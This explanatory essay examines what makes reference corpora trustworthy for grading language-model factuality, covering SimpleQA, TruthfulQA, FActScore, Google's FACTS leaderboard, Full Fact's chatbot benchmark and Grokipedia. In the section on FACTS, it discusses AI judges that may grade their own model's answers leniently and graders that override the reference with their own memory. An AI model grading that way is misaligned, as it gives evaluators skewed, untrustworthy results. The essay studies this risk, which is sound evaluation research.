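# What makes a reference corpus count as truthful for evaluating language model outputs

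## What a reference corpus is and what it means to call one true

A reference corpus is any body of text or answers that an evaluation treats as true and compares model outputs with. Language models produce fluent text whether or not it is accurate, so measuring how often they get facts right requires comparing their outputs with something else. The corpus may be a list of questions with answers, an encyclopedia, a document that the user supplied, or the open web. If it contains a mistake, a model gains a point for repeating the mistake and loses one for giving the correct answer.

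### From the world to a grade

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. One question asks how long, in years and days, Prafullachandra Natwarlal Bhagwati served as Chief Justice of India. The reference answer (often called the gold answer), the answer the set records as correct, is 1 year, 161 days. A model replied that Bhagwati served from July 12, 1985 to December 20, 1986, which it gave as 1 year and 162 days. An automatic grader, a language model that decides whether an output matches the reference answer, marked the reply incorrect.

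*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up version of the set, reports this case and reverses the grade. Its revised reference accepts anything from 160 to 162 days. July 12 to December 20 is 161 days if one leaves out an end day and 162 if one counts both, so neither the model nor the reference had Bhagwati's career wrong.

A published source records when the judge was in office, somebody draws a reference answer from that source, and the grade depends on that answer. Errors can enter at every step.

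Sources can be wrong. In May 2005 an anonymous editor wrote a hoax Wikipedia article that called the journalist John Seigenthaler a suspect in the assassinations of John F. Kennedy and Robert F. Kennedy, and the claim stood until September. An evaluator who relied on Wikipedia that summer would have marked a truthful output about Seigenthaler as false. More often, sources disagree. Haas and colleagues compared SimpleQA's listed web pages with the answers of models that could search the web. Based on this comparison, they cut 101 questions with non-numeric answers because the question was ambiguous or the sources pointed to more than one answer, and another 44 because the numbers in the sources differed from the recorded answer by more than 5%.

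Someone then has to turn the source into an answer. Haas and colleagues found date questions whose reference answers were either more or less precise than the question asked for. They also found listed web pages that had nothing to do with the question. Choosing between 161 and 162 days is also part of this step, since the dates alone do not settle it.

The last step is to compare the model's answer with the reference answer. The instructions for SimpleQA's original grader required agreement to the last significant figure. A model that answered that Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,532 visitors in 2018 failed because the reference answer was 2,111,578.

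A grader can also ignore the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced each reference answer in existing question sets with a wrong one of the same type, such as a different person's name. They then asked thirteen models to grade candidate answers against the replacement. A grader should mark a candidate correct when it matches the reference provided, even if that reference is wrong. On SciQ, a set of science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o graded 98.5% of candidates correctly with the original references and 49.8% with randomly swapped ones. Half the candidates matched the reference, so random guessing would have done about as well. The later GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

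*Task Matters* (2025) describes the same leaning in GPT-4o, based on a small sample of 50 examples graded by hand. It also suggests that stronger models may be worse graders, because GPT-5.2 lost the most accuracy on a test of its own knowledge when a text contradicted that knowledge. But that test did not involve grading, and the direct test of GPT-5 suggests the opposite. When a grader overrules the reference, it uses its own unchecked memory as a second reference. This will sometimes correct for a faulty reference answer, but it will also mark a model wrong for knowing something newer than the grader does.

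### Four kinds of reference

SimpleQA is an *answer key*, a reference corpus of questions paired with reference answers. Answer keys suit short answers and quick scoring, and most benchmarks (standard tests for language models) use fixed answers. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching.

An answer key is little help when a model writes several paragraphs. The evaluator instead splits the text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checks them against a *knowledge source*, a body of documents such as Wikipedia. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji et al., 2025) does this in a task called LongWiki. For example, a language model splits a sentence about the flag of the Empress of Japan into the claims that the flag has a chrysanthemum design, that it has a white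 background, and that it is square. A search program finds Wikipedia pages whose titles contain names from the prompt, cuts the pages into short passages, and keeps the five best matches for each claim. A language model then decides whether those passages support the claim. A true claim can fail this check because the search missed the right passage or because Wikipedia doesn't contain the fact.

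With a *supplied document*, the model has to summarize a text or answer questions from it, and the evaluator judges the output only against that text. FaithEval, one of the tests that Bang and colleagues include, deliberately uses some documents that contradict common knowledge, and the correct answer is still the one that follows from the document.

The remaining kind is a *collection of claims with verdicts*, statements that somebody has already labelled true or false. Researchers in automated fact-checking use them to test whether a system can evaluate statements rather than produce them. The same dataset can also serve as an answer key. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) gives each question a set of true answers and a set of false ones. For the question of where Walt Disney's body is, one true answer is that he was buried in Forest Lawn Memorial Park, and the false answers draw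 on theories that his body is frozen or lies under a theme-park ride. People use the benchmark as an answer key, but Lin and colleagues also trained an automatic grader on about 6,900 of these labelled answers.

### Factuality, grounding and hallucination

Factuality means that an output agrees with the facts, while grounding means that it agrees with a document supplied to the model, whether or not that document is true. People use the word *hallucination* for failures of both, which causes confusion.

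*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character and has no real address. Someone who works on summarization might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the text, but someone who works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

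Bang and colleagues want to separate the two ideas. Factuality, they argue, "requires an oracle external to the model", that is, an authority outside the model that fixes what is true. They add that people may find such an authority hard to define and may dispute it. Hallucination they define by what the model had access to. An output hallucinates if it is inconsistent with the training data (*extrinsic* hallucination) or with the input (*intrinsic* hallucination). Three of their examples concern the Summer Olympics:

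- A model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest host, after the 2024 Games in Paris. The answer is false, but it agrees with the training data, so it is no hallucination.
- A model names Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games. This is false and an extrinsic hallucination.
- A document places the 2024 Games on Mars. Asked where they took place according to the document, a model answers Paris. This is true and an intrinsic hallucination.

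Liu and colleagues would keep the single word "hallucination" and state what an output is judged against. They say every test assumes a reference world, a view of what the model can observe of it, and a policy for conflicts between sources. An output is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under that reference and policy. Claims that the reference cannot settle count as unknown. If the reference is the real world after the Paris Games, the Tokyo answer is presumably a hallucination after all.

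The two groups reasonably disagree about whether a model should be judged on facts it had no way of learning, but this affects the reference corpus less than one might expect. In practice, Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as the internal oracle. They assume that most advanced models trained on it, rather than inspecting each model's training data, and they generate questions and reference answers from its pages. When they checked a subset, 97.2% of the generated answers were correct.

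*HalluWorld* (2026), a companion benchmark by Liu and colleagues, avoids the problem by using invented worlds. Its labels come from the state of a simulator, which defines the facts, so the reference cannot be wrong about them. But the test covers only invented worlds, so an evaluator who cares about Chief Justices or Olympic hosts still needs a record of the real world.

### The standard of truth in TruthfulQA

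Many benchmarks leave their central concept vague. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed defined what they set out to measure, and they classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested. TruthfulQA is more explicit than most. Lin and colleagues wrote its 817 questions to draw out falsehoods that some people believe. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. They took the true answers from Wikipedia or another listed source and added common variations.

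TruthfulQA counts a claim as true only if it states "the literal truth about the real world". Claims that are true only within a belief system or tradition count as false, such as the astrological claim that Libras have friendly personalities. The paper compares this standard to that of scientific articles or Wikipedia.

Since real answers are often partly true, each answer gets a truth score between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that it is true. Human evaluators choose one of 13 labels for the answer, and a table that Lin and colleagues fixed in advance converts the label to a score. A "mostly true" answer gets 0.9, a qualified truth 0.8, a statement that is only sometimes true 0.2, and a mixture of true and false 0.1. For the headline results, any answer that scores 0.5 or above counts as truthful. A self-contradictory answer gets 0.49, which is just below that threshold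 and hard to interpret as a probability.

Lin and colleagues, who created TruthfulQA, define a truthful answer as one that avoids asserting a false statement. A refusal asserts nothing, so "No comment" gets a truthfulness score of 1.0. They accept that a model could be perfectly truthful by giving that answer to every question, so they score informativeness separately. In SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues instead grade each answer as correct, incorrect or "not attempted". The same cautious model can therefore do very well on TruthfulQA's main measure and only moderately well on SimpleQA's.

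Lin and colleagues also checked whether outsiders agreed with their verdicts. They showed one person, the validator, 100 random questions, each with one true and one false reference answer, and asked which was true. The validator disagreed with them on 7%. A second person, the participant, answered 250 random questions with internet access and a suggested limit of two minutes each, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of those answers false. They attributed part of both figures to haste, and estimated that real disagreement accounted for 3 to 4 percentage points of the validator's figure and 2 of the participant's. They then reworded 43 questions to make them less ambiguous, and concluded that people who read the instructions would dispute 2 to 6% of the evaluations.

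That range is less certain than it looks, since it rests on two people. Seven disagreements in a hundred are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 14%, and the question writers themselves decided which disagreements were the outsiders' mistakes. The exercise also measures only agreement, so it would miss any misconception that the validator and the writers shared. Still, Lin and colleagues sensibly concluded from it that very small differences between models' scores could come from the evaluation alone. In 2021 this hardly mattered, because the best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of questions, against a human baseline of 94%. That baseline came from the same participant as the 6% figure and is 100% minus that figure.

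### Truth and verifiability

Lin and colleagues compare their standard to Wikipedia's, but the two differ. Wikipedia's verifiability policy, as worded in 2024, requires a reliable, published source for any addition, "even if you are sure something is true". An older version made the threshold for inclusion "verifiability, not truth".

A claim can meet one of these standards and fail the other. A historian who finds an unknown letter may learn something true that editors can't add to Wikipedia until somebody publishes it. A respected newspaper's mistake can satisfy the policy until another source corrects it. Wikipedia's essay *Verifiability, and truth*, which is not official policy, argues against this second result and says that content should also conform to known facts. But an editor would normally establish those facts by consulting another source, which could also be wrong.

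The policy also bars editors from citing Wikipedia articles as sources, because they are user-generated. Evaluators often use Wikipedia as a source. Bang and colleagues estimate that around 80% of SimpleQA's questions rest on it, and LongWiki uses only Wikipedia. The rule prevents Wikipedia from supporting itself, which isn't a concern for an outside evaluator. But the evaluator still gets only a record of what reliable sources have published. When LongWiki's grader marks a claim as supported, the claim agrees with Wikipedia, and it is true only if the editors and their sources got it right.

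When sources disagree, editors following the policy should give each side its due weight, but an answer key normally allows only one answer.

### Five properties

Calling a corpus true can thus mean several things, and it helps to keep five properties apart.

*Correctness* is agreement between the reference and the world. The key error rate measures incorrectness in an answer key as the share of items whose reference answer is wrong.

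A question has a *single answer* if every competent reader would understand it the same way and accept the same reply. Wei and colleagues aimed for this by requiring a "single, indisputable answer", but it is harder to achieve than it sounds. Another SimpleQA question asks how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The reference answer is 200. One model answered that she could classify three a minute, or 180 an hour. Haas and colleagues call such a reply approximately correct, but it falls outside the margin of about 1% that they usually allow for numbers of that size.

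A question's wording can cause the same problem. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) discusses the question "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", whose reference answer is the actress who plays the girl in the 2003 film. A model answered the more obvious question, correctly explaining that the two children have no names. A question like this can have a correct reference answer and still produce wrong grades.

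*Stability* means that a correct answer stays correct. Time-sensitive questions lack it because their correct answers change as the world changes. For example, the Paris Games will not always be the latest Summer Olympics, and a few of TruthfulQA's answers are already out of date.

*Coverage* is the share of relevant true claims that a knowledge source contains. Low coverage does harm only when the evaluator treats a missing claim as false rather than unknown, which is an easy mistake to make. Bang and colleagues count unverifiable answers as hallucinations, along with incorrect ones, in their short-answer task. This is defensible because they generated each question from a page that contains the answer. Applying the same rule to free-form text would penalize a model for every true statement that the source lacks.

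*Internal consistency* means that no two parts of the corpus contradict each other. If an encyclopedia gives Bhagwati's tenure as one year and 161 days on one page and one year and 162 days on another, a claim about it could pass or fail depending on which passage the search retrieved. An evaluator can test consistency, unlike correctness, using only the corpus. A contradiction shows that at least one entry is wrong, though not which one. A lack of contradictions does not show that the entries are correct, since the document that put the 2024 Olympics on Mars was also consistent.

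## Who curates reference corpora and with what interests

The person or company that decides what a reference corpus contains often has something to gain from the result. OpenAI, for example, wrote SimpleQA and sells models that are scored on it. Wikipedia's editors don't have models to sell, but their opinions can affect what they write. Before relying on a curator, an evaluator should ask what the curator can know, what the curator is rewarded for, and who else can change an answer.

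### The curators

AI companies see what people ask chatbots and where models fail, and they can pay people to check thousands of answers. They benefit when their newest model tops a leaderboard, and also when the test is hard, since a new model can't stand out on a benchmark that every model has nearly mastered. Outsiders can correct a company's answer key only if the company publishes it. OpenAI published SimpleQA, and Haas and colleagues at Google, a competitor, corrected it and reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored best on the corrected version. Their corrections may still be right, and anyone can compare the two versions.

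Annotators hired by companies rely on what they can find on the web in the time allowed, and their pay depends on following instructions. An annotator who thinks the instructions are mistaken can usually change the answer key only by persuading the client.

Academic authors know their methods and sometimes the subject. They gain publications and citations by releasing a benchmark that others adopt, but very little by rechecking its answers three years later. Other researchers can publish corrections, though copies of the old version stay in use. Academics also build benchmarks with company researchers. Lin and Evans, who were at Oxford, wrote TruthfulQA with Hilton, who was at OpenAI.

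Wikipedia's volunteers work on subjects they care about, and almost anyone can correct them. This is the most open way to curate a reference corpus, but the content depends on who chooses to edit. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites earlier research that found bias in many articles on US politics, and an argument that much of Wikipedia's bias comes from the limited diversity of its editors.

Subject experts are valuable because they know things that a web search won't turn up, but for the same reason only another expert can easily show that they are wrong. Payment schemes can give them an incentive other than accuracy, as when Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, offered prizes for questions that models failed. Companies also use experts to define a good answer. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes automatic graders that the company calibrated to match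 its experts' evaluations of chatbot answers about the news. By this measure, about 9% of ChatGPT's responses contained at least one inaccuracy, compared with 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok.

Fact-checking organisations know how to trace a public claim to its source, and they can sometimes get the source corrected. For example, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact found that Stirling Council's website put the weekly payment to asylum seekers in catered accommodation at £8.86, when the rate had been £9.95 since June 2025. The council corrected its page (Full Fact, *Scottish council corrects outdated asylum seeker support figure*, 2026).

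Researchers also use fact-checkers' verdicts as answer keys. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated over 18 years. Each model had to predict which of six labels PolitiFact chose, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". A model could disagree with PolitiFact by picking a neighbouring label without being wrong about the facts.

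Fact-checkers rely on a reputation for accuracy, but they also need money. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers*, a survey of 141 organisations, 76% called their finances vulnerable or in crisis. Meta's fact-checking programme supplied on average 34.3% of their income in 2025, down from 45.5%. Many of them therefore depend on Meta, whose language models they might have to judge.

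Language models now draft questions, propose answers and grade outputs. A model can draw only on its training data and whatever a search tool returns, and training tends to reward it for answers that graders like. Its mistakes stay in the corpus unless a person or another system looks for them. The risk grows when the corpus is used to test models from the same company.

### Gemini's part in FACTS

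*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi et al., 2025) introduced a suite of factuality tests made by Google. Its four parts cover questions about images (Multimodal), questions to answer from memory (Parametric), questions that need a web search (Search), and long answers based on a supplied document (Grounding). The overall score is the average of the four. Two of Google's own models scored highest, Gemini 3 Pro with 68.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 62.1%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 with 61.8%.

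Gemini's role is largest in Parametric, which has 2,104 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, using search, wrote a provisional answer to each candidate question. The team kept a question only if Gemini's search results included a Wikipedia page that supported the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the only judge of the models' final answers, including its own.

This could help Gemini models in two ways. Any wrong reference answer that remained would tend to be a mistake Gemini had made, and a related model might gain a point by repeating it. The judge might also be lenient towards answers that resemble its own. In Grounding, another part of the suite, Cheng and colleagues use both Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges because earlier research had found that models favour their own outputs.

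Google built in three safeguards. The first concerns adversarial selection, which means keeping only questions that chosen models fail. Google used five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so that the selection would not target the particular weaknesses of the commercial models in the ranking. This is sensible, but at that stage an answer counted as correct only if it matched Gemini's draft, so an open-weight model that was right where Gemini was wrong counted as failing.

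Three outside annotators checked each item against the web to catch such cases, and they could correct or discard it. That should have removed most of Gemini's errors. But the annotators saw Gemini's answer and a supporting link before they started, and people find it easier to confirm a plausible answer than to come up with a different one. The check would have been stronger if some annotators had answered without seeing Gemini's answer.

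Cheng and colleagues tested the sole judge against a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, and the panel produced the same ranking. However, one of the three panel members was still Gemini, and the paper doesn't give the panel's scores, so an advantage too small to change the ranking could have gone unnoticed.

In Parametric, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and Grok 4, the best model from another company, scored 58.6%. For bias alone to create that gap, the reference answers and the judge would have had to favour Gemini on about 375 questions. That is hard to believe, because most answers are a name, a place or a number, which leaves a judge little room for discretion. A much smaller bias could have decided second place overall, since Gemini 2.5 Pro would fall level with GPT-5 if it lost about one percentage point in Parametric, or roughly 21 questions.

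The selection of questions for Search worked against Gemini. Google removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and for some subsets it also removed questions that a Gemini model could answer with search. Gemini 2.5 Flash then came last of the fifteen models on Search, with 60.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro trailed GPT-5 by almost 14 points. The newer Gemini 3 Pro still came first, with 83.8%. The selection probably explains part of the older models' deficit, so Google's choices seem to have lost its models some points, though they may also have gained them some.

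Outsiders can check the 1,052 public Parametric questions for errors but have to take the other half on trust. Google keeps that half private to stop developers from training on it, and Kaggle, which Google owns, runs the evaluations.

### Full Fact's benchmark

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, argues that AI companies should not be marking their own homework. It is the first report from a benchmark that Full Fact runs itself. For ten weeks the charity put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day. They ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and asylum support. Staff then graded repeated responses by hand against five criteria:

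- *Factuality* covers whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- *Transparency* covers whether the chatbot cites good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion.
- *Timeliness* covers whether the information is current.
- *Consistency* covers whether the answer stays materially the same from day to day and when the question is worded differently.
- *Civic responsibility* covers balance on questions that matter to democracy, and whether the answer avoids amplifying misinformation.

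The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. Some gave outdated figures as current. Several presented a rule from one of the UK's four nations as if it applied in all of them, and one stopped answering coherently.

The appendix includes all 22 questions with Full Fact's benchmark answers, so critics can dispute any of them, which they can't do with Google's private questions. However, a developer could tune a chatbot to the published answers. Asking the questions daily for ten weeks yields up to 70 responses per question from each chatbot, which is plenty for measuring consistency, but the responses cover only 22 topics. The set is so small that a single bad benchmark answer would affect 4.5% of the questions, compared with 0.05% in Parametric. Full Fact also graded the responses itself, using criteria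 that leave room for judgment, especially civic responsibility.

Full Fact has interests of its own. Its income in 2025 was £3,054,478, according to its *Funding* page. The listed payments from Meta and Google, including one through a Google-backed fund, total about £767,000, a quarter of that income. The largest was £342,712 from Meta for checking claims on its platforms. The benchmark has a separate funder, the Patrick J McGovern Foundation, which gave £400,000 to cover the first year (Tobitt, 2026, *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m*).

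Full Fact has tested Google's models, and its relationship with the company could bias it in either direction. Full Fact (2025) announced that Google had ended its support, after providing more than £1 million the year before. The charity said it thought the decision reflected a perceived need to please the US administration. It later cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its staff. Its head of public affairs told Tobitt that he hoped Google would return. Full Fact therefore has both a grievance against Google and a reason not to offend it.

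Meta is the more awkward case because it still pays Full Fact. In an earlier trial, which began in February 2026 and was separate from the benchmark, Full Fact questioned Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims circulating online, but not Meta's chatbot. There may be an ordinary reason for the omission, and nothing suggests that Meta requested it, but a charity that tests AI companies would do well to explain such a choice.

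Full Fact defends itself through rules and disclosure. Its safeguards include a cross-party board, a conflict-of-interest policy and limits on staff's political activity. Its *Donation refusal policy* rules out donations from governments and says that funders are not exempt from fact checking. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, the charity promises to publish the results in full and to hold chatbots to the editorial standards it applies to public figures. These measures don't remove the funding problem, but they let readers see where the money comes from.

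The companies criticised the earlier trial, in which Full Fact had counted 39 major errors in five months, for a different reason. OpenAI replied that the charity had used a programming interface rather than the ordinary ChatGPT, and Google added that some of the Gemini models were out of date. Full Fact answered that it couldn't tell which version people were using in the apps, so it had sampled three, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. These objections make the error count a weaker guide to what ordinary users see, but they don't cast doubt on the reference, since neither company disputed in its reply that the images were fake.

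Some chatbots in the trial also corrected their answers after Full Fact published an article on the claim, often citing the article. This helps users, but an evaluator can't treat a later match between chatbot and reference as agreement between two independent sources, because the chatbot got its answer from the people who wrote the reference.

### Grokipedia and the claim to rewrite the record

The curators described so far mostly work from existing records, but Elon Musk wants to replace one. In June 2025 he wrote that his company xAI would use its model Grok to rewrite the whole corpus of human knowledge, filling gaps and deleting errors, and then retrain on the result. On October 27 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, with 885,279 articles. Musk promised "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". PolitiFact quotes him describing the method as researching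 the rest of the internet, correcting Wikipedia's articles and adding context.

Much of Grokipedia's first release was copied or adapted from Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared nearly all of its articles, collected within three days of the launch, with Wikipedia's. About 56% carried a notice that the text was adapted from Wikipedia. Some articles without the notice also matched Wikipedia word for word. The entry on an Indian power station even kept a typo, "Commissioned on 1996". An evaluator who checks a claim in both encyclopedias may therefore be reading the same text twice.

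The sourcing differed more than the text. Triedman and Mantzarlis assessed it using Wikipedia editors' ratings of 880 frequently discussed websites and a set of outside scores that combine expert ratings of news sites.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sites that Wikipedia's editors call generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to sites they call generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
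| Articles citing at least one site they have blacklisted | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to sites with an outside score of 0.6 or more out of 1 | 27.4% | 21.3% |
| Academic sites among the 100 most cited | 2 | 19 |

A defender of Grokipedia could object that the editors' list is Wikipedia's own standard, and that Triedman works part-time for an arm of the Wikimedia Foundation, as the paper discloses. The outside scores answer much of this objection because they show the same pattern. The figure for blacklisted sites needs some care because Grokipedia's articles are much longer and cite about twice as many sources, so each has more chances to include a bad one. Blacklisted sites make up only 0.1% of all Grokipedia's citations, compared with 0.04% of Wikipedia's. But Grokipedia's include 42 citations to the neo-Nazi site Stormfront, which Wikipedia never cites.

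More citations do not mean better support. PsyPost's *AI-generated Grokipedia articles are longer, less readable and cite fewer sources* reports that Grokipedia averages 20 references per thousand words, against 35 in Wikipedia. The figures come from a Dublin study of nearly 18,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited pages. Trinity College Dublin's *Study on Grokipedia's right-leaning news sources* reports that the study also found a substantial group of articles that diverged in sourcing and political leaning. PolitiFact examined passages that Grokipedia had added or changed and found claims that the citations didn't support, claims with no reference, and misleading or opinionated claims.

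Musk's complaint that Wikipedia is biased has some merit. Taha Yasseri, who has studied both encyclopedias, accepts it but argues that Grokipedia will be at best no better. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia and the risks of invented knowledge* also reports his warning that readers easily mistake fluency for reliability. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* describes an earlier comparison in which both leaned left overall, Grokipedia somewhat less. Someone who thinks Wikipedia leans too far left could count that as an improvement, but it would not make up for weaker sources, because moving a claim towards the political centre doesn't make it better supported.

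Triedman and Mantzarlis note in Grokipedia's favour that it draws more on academic and government sources and that some of its articles are easier to read. Its handling of corrections is harder to defend. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) explains that readers can suggest changes but can't make them, and that an AI system mediates the editorial decisions. If xAI used Grokipedia to evaluate Grok, the company would control the model, the reference and the corrections, whereas Google asked outsiders to check its answers.

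### The "truth-seeking" requirement in US federal purchasing

The US government has set truthfulness requirements for the language models it buys. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on July 23, 2025, tells agencies to buy only models that meet two principles. The "truth-seeking" principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The "ideological neutrality" principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order doesn't restrict what companies sell to other customers.

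It also doesn't name a reference corpus. On December 11, 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing policy, issued memorandum M-26-04, which requires agencies to write the two principles into their contracts for language models. At a minimum, agencies must obtain the vendor's acceptable use policy, documentation of the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the requirement now applies through individual contracts. A vendor that breaks the terms and fails to fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay the cost of shutting the system down.

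Supporters can point to real failures, such as the order's example of a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in its images. Any encyclopedia would show those images to be wrong. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, called the approach fairly light, since a developer can often comply by disclosing how it steers a model. The order's definition of truth-seeking also seems reasonable, because few evaluators would object to accuracy and admitted uncertainty.

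Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, urged the large AI companies to resist the order, arguing that the administration was using government power to push private firms towards its political views. This worry has some basis, because the order is presented as neutral but singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma. The guidance reduces the problem because it mainly calls for documents rather than a score on an official answer key. But when a user reports an answer as untrue, an agency official still has to decide which source to believe, and that official works for the administration that wrote the rule.

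## Choosing the sources that answers rest on

Anyone who judges a disputed answer has to decide which source to believe. Most reference corpora draw on an encyclopedia, the open web, specialist literature, official records, or a mixture of these. None is best for every claim, and switching sources can change the score of the same text by 30 percentage points.

### What speaks for each kind of source

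Official records are strongest when the body that keeps the record also decides the fact. One SimpleQA question asks on what date the Recording Industry Association of America certified Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* Gold. The association's register settles this, because the album is certified when the association says so. An official website is weaker evidence for facts that another body decides. Full Fact found an outdated asylum payment on Stirling Council's website, for example, but central government sets that rate and the council only repeated it. Official records also cover few of the things people ask about, and they can be slow to obtain. Wei and colleagues found that Wikipedia and history.com give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. Nixon's service file would be better evidence than either, but few annotators will request it to write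 one question.

Specialist literature goes into the most detail on science and medicine, and its writers usually explain how they know what they claim. But studies often contradict each other, and it takes expertise to tell which one to trust. Even a textbook that describes a condition thoroughly may have no sentence that matches what a chatbot told a particular patient.

The open web has the widest coverage and the newest information. *PASS-FC* (2025), which describes a fact-checking system, calls search engines unavoidable for real-world fact-checking because they give access to one of the largest continuously updated bodies of knowledge. It also warns that Google's results may change over time. Two evaluators checking the same output a month apart may therefore reach different verdicts, and neither can easily reconstruct the search results the other saw.

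An encyclopedia's editors have already compared sources and summarized them in plain language, so a short claim has a good chance of matching a sentence in the text. Wikipedia is also free to download, so researchers can save a copy from a particular day and check every model against the same text. But the editors' omissions and mistakes then become part of the evaluation.

### How much rests on Wikipedia

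Wikipedia is a listed source for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. Fandom, which hosts encyclopedias written by fans, is next with 410, followed by British university sites with 154 and the film database IMDb with 121.

The cleaned-up version mostly followed this pattern. Haas and colleagues removed 809 questions, 30% of those left at that stage, because the listed pages belonged to publishers that restrict how AI companies use their sites. This respects the publishers' wishes, but it also means that a publisher's policy on web crawlers can determine which facts a benchmark tests. The most frequent websites among the remaining references were mostly established encyclopedias, and Haas and colleagues concluded that the sources were credible and varied. It is reasonable to call them credible, but the dominance of encyclopedias is odd evidence that they are varied.

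Cheng and colleagues made Wikipedia mandatory for FACTS Parametric because they assume, like Bang and colleagues, that language models trained on it, not because it is accurate. Under that assumption, a model that fails a question probably saw the answer in training and failed to recall it, so the question is fairer than one about a fact from an obscure archive. But the same assumption implies that models probably also trained on Wikipedia's mistakes, and a model scores points for reproducing any that remain in the reference answers.

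*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) introduces 3,000 short questions and 600 long ones about 600 topics, all drawn from Wikipedia because of its "factual reliability and broad coverage". The researchers checked by hand that each correct answer appears in Wikipedia. This catches questions that a language model garbled while writing them, but it can't catch errors in Wikipedia, because the questions come from there too.

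### FActScore and the problem of coverage

Reliance on one encyclopedia matters more for long texts, because a model can mention facts that nobody chose in advance. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, introduced what became the standard way of scoring such texts. They asked three systems to write biographies of 183 people and scored each biography in three steps:

1. A language model splits the biography into atomic facts, and human annotators correct the list.
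2. Other annotators look up each fact in the English Wikipedia and label it supported, not supported, or irrelevant to the request.
3. The biography's score is the number of supported facts divided by the number of all facts.

A system's FActScore is the average share of supported facts across all the biographies it agreed to write. For example, a sentence listing the singer Ylona Garcia's television appearances splits into eight facts, such as that she appeared in *ASAP* and that *ASAP* is a TV show. The annotators found support for four, found none for two, and called two irrelevant because they describe a programme in which she had not been shown to appear. The sentence therefore scores 50%.

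InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. Human annotation cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. It checks each fact much as LongWiki does but searches only the person's own Wikipedia page.

Min and colleagues hold that a statement's truthfulness should depend on a source that the intended users trust, and they state three assumptions about how facts relate to that source. They don't present the score as a measure of truth in general.

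FActScore assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact. Pairs of annotators gave the same label in 88% to 96% of cases, depending on the system, and about 70% of their disagreements came from facts that were open to debate. For instance, Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer has "inventor" in its title, but according to its text, somebody else invented the metal detector decades before Fischer patented his. Annotators could reasonably disagree about whether the page supports the claim that Fischer was an inventor.

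The score weights every fact equally, so a wrong date of death lowers it no more than a wrong statement about a minor television role, and a model can raise it by adding trivial truths. It also ignores omissions, so Min and colleagues recommend reporting it together with the number of facts per response and the share of requests that the model declined.

Finally, they assume that pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap. They thought Wikipedia's pages about people met this condition reasonably well, though their annotators found exceptions. One page gave the start of Tim Fischer's term as Australia's ambassador to the Holy See as 2009 in the text and 2008 in a table.

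The formula also treats a fact that Wikipedia omits the same as one that Wikipedia contradicts. To see how often this penalizes a true statement, Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 facts from ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people that Wikipedia didn't support, and found support for three. One was that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir called *Cut*, which Google Books listed but Wikipedia didn't mention. They concluded that Wikipedia contains most of the important information available elsewhere.

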